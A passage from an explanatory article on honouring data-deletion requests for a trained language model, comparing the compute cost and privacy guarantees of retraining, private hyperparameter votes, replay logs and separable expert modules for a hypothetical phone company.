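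If all of Maya's conversations had been held out and none had led to alignment examples, a company that had saved the four tuned models could do the rerun in at most 40 processor-hours. It would need all 40 only if a different model won and had to be aligned.

A bounded target keeps the old rate but limits in advance what the choice can reveal. The tuning has to be private from the start, and one way to achieve this is a vote. The company divides its customers into 100 groups by account number. Each group's conversations are used to train four trial models and to score them on that group's held-out conversations, and the group votes for the best rate. The company then picks a rate at random, with probabilities proportional to

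e^(0.1 · votes).

If the votes are 55, 30, 10 and 5, the favourite has a 91% chance of winning. Maya belongs to only one group, so her data can move at most one vote. Moving one vote changes the probability of any choice by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her data was used could not become more than 55% sure either way from the learning rate alone.

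Each group holds 1% of the data, so the 400 trial runs together take about as much computation as four full tuning runs. Training the real model takes one more run, which adds 100 processor-hours to the original computation. After Maya's request, the company keeps the rate and retrains the model, which takes 140 processor-hours.

| | Fixed-setting retraining | Full-pipeline rerun | Bounded target |
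|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours for one request | 140 | 440 | 140, plus 100 extra before release |
| Guarantee | Exact for the old rate; none relative to the rerun | Exact | Within ε = 0.2 of a rerun that includes the private vote |
| What the learning rate can reveal | In the worst case, that her conversation was there | Nothing about her | A shift from even odds to at most 55% |
| What a comparison of the old and new models can reveal | Possibly her data | Possibly her data | Possibly her data |

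The bound weakens as more people leave. After ten requests it is ε = 2, which allows a factor of 7.4, so the company would have to rerun the vote from time to time. The vote may also choose a poor learning rate, because each trial model trains on 500 conversations and the best rate for 500 may not suit 50,000. Fewer, larger groups would help, but each vote would then count for more, so the company would need either a noisier choice or a higher ε.

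For Maya's stated purpose, fixed-setting retraining is probably enough. The learning rate would reveal her only to someone who already had nearly all the company's data, and the EDPB's test covers only means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Everalbum order, read literally, would require a stricter target, as would a different purpose, such as undoing an attack in which someone planted the held-out conversation to make the company choose a bad learning rate.

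### Designs that make a strict target affordable

Data is easiest to delete before training. The EDPB suggests waiting for a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, and letting people opt out from the start without conditions. It also suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones. If Maya had made her request during a waiting period, the company would have had to erase only some files. These measures cannot help people who change their minds later, and a long wait makes the training data less current.

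Handling requests together also reduces the computing time per request. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to tell someone what it has done about their request, so the phone company might be able to retrain once a month. If 30 customers ask in the same month, rerunning the full pipeline takes about 15 processor-hours per request instead of 440.

**Votes that can change one at a time.** If the company stores every group's vote, the voting scheme also lets it make the choice again without repeating all the trials, much as SISA retrains only the affected shard. After Maya's request, only her group has to retrain its four trial models, which takes 4 processor-hours. The company then applies the selection rule to the updated votes, using the random number it saved from the first choice. With tuning and alignment, the total is 144 processor-hours, compared with 540 to repeat the whole voting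 pipeline. For 30 requests, which would fall in about 26 different groups, the total is 244, or about 8 per request.

This gives an exact full-pipeline rerun for 3% more computation than retraining with fixed settings. It requires that customers stay in the same groups when others leave, and that people don't base their requests on the published model. It also still has the weakness of choosing a rate from small trials.

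**Replay logs.** A log of the batch order, seeds and learning rates takes up little space (a few megabytes for Abdullah X's large model), but it saves the phone company little computation. If five conversations are scattered at random through the first epoch, the earliest will appear, on average, a sixth of the way through it. Restarting from a checkpoint just before that point would still mean repeating about 94% of the three-epoch run, which saves about 6 processor-hours out of 100.

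The savings are larger if the examples people are likely to delete come late in training. The phone company could train on licensed text first and on customer conversations last. But the order of the data changes the model, so the company would have to choose this order before the first release and include it in the specification.

The log is most useful as evidence, because a second team with the same hardware and software can replay the run and check that it produces the same weights. For a full-pipeline rerun, the company also has to log the trial runs.

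If the company chose the learning rate using only conversations written by its staff, which nobody can withdraw, fixed-setting retraining and the full-pipeline rerun would be the same, and would take 140 processor-hours. At ten minutes each, staff would need 333 hours to write 2,000 test conversations, and the company would also need conversations to train the trial models.

The learning rate may be worse if it is chosen using messages written by staff, which may be shorter and politer than customers' messages. The company will want to check the rate on real conversations, but if it rejects the rate because of the result, customers' data has influenced the choice. It could avoid this by setting a range of acceptable rates in advance, or by making the check private.

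**Separable modules.** A developer can also keep each source of data in its own part of the model. Weijia Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built a language model this way in *FlexOlmo* (2025). The model is a mixture of experts, a network with parallel parts called experts and a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. Each data owner trains one expert on their own data alongside a fixed public model, without seeing anyone else's data. The developer then combines the experts without further joint training.

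The developer can withdraw a dataset by removing its expert, without any further training. The other experts never depended on that data, so the remaining model is the one the other owners would have built without it. Across 31 tasks, adding the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The largest version had 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active at a time, so being able to remove datasets this way means storing and running a larger model.

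Removing an expert deletes a whole dataset, and Maya is only one of many customers. Suppose the phone company trained seven regional experts of equal size. To delete her conversations, it would retrain only her region's expert, which takes about 14 processor-hours instead of 100. If each region chose its own learning rate, trying all four rates again would take about 57 processor-hours.

If the company aligns the combined model at the end, that stage depends on every expert, so the company has to repeat it after each deletion. The full-pipeline rerun then takes about 97 processor-hours. The company could instead align the public model first and keep it fixed, but training the experts afterwards might weaken the model's refusals. A single learning rate for all seven regions would also make the modules depend on each other again, because Maya's conversations could affect the experts for regions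 where she has never been a customer.
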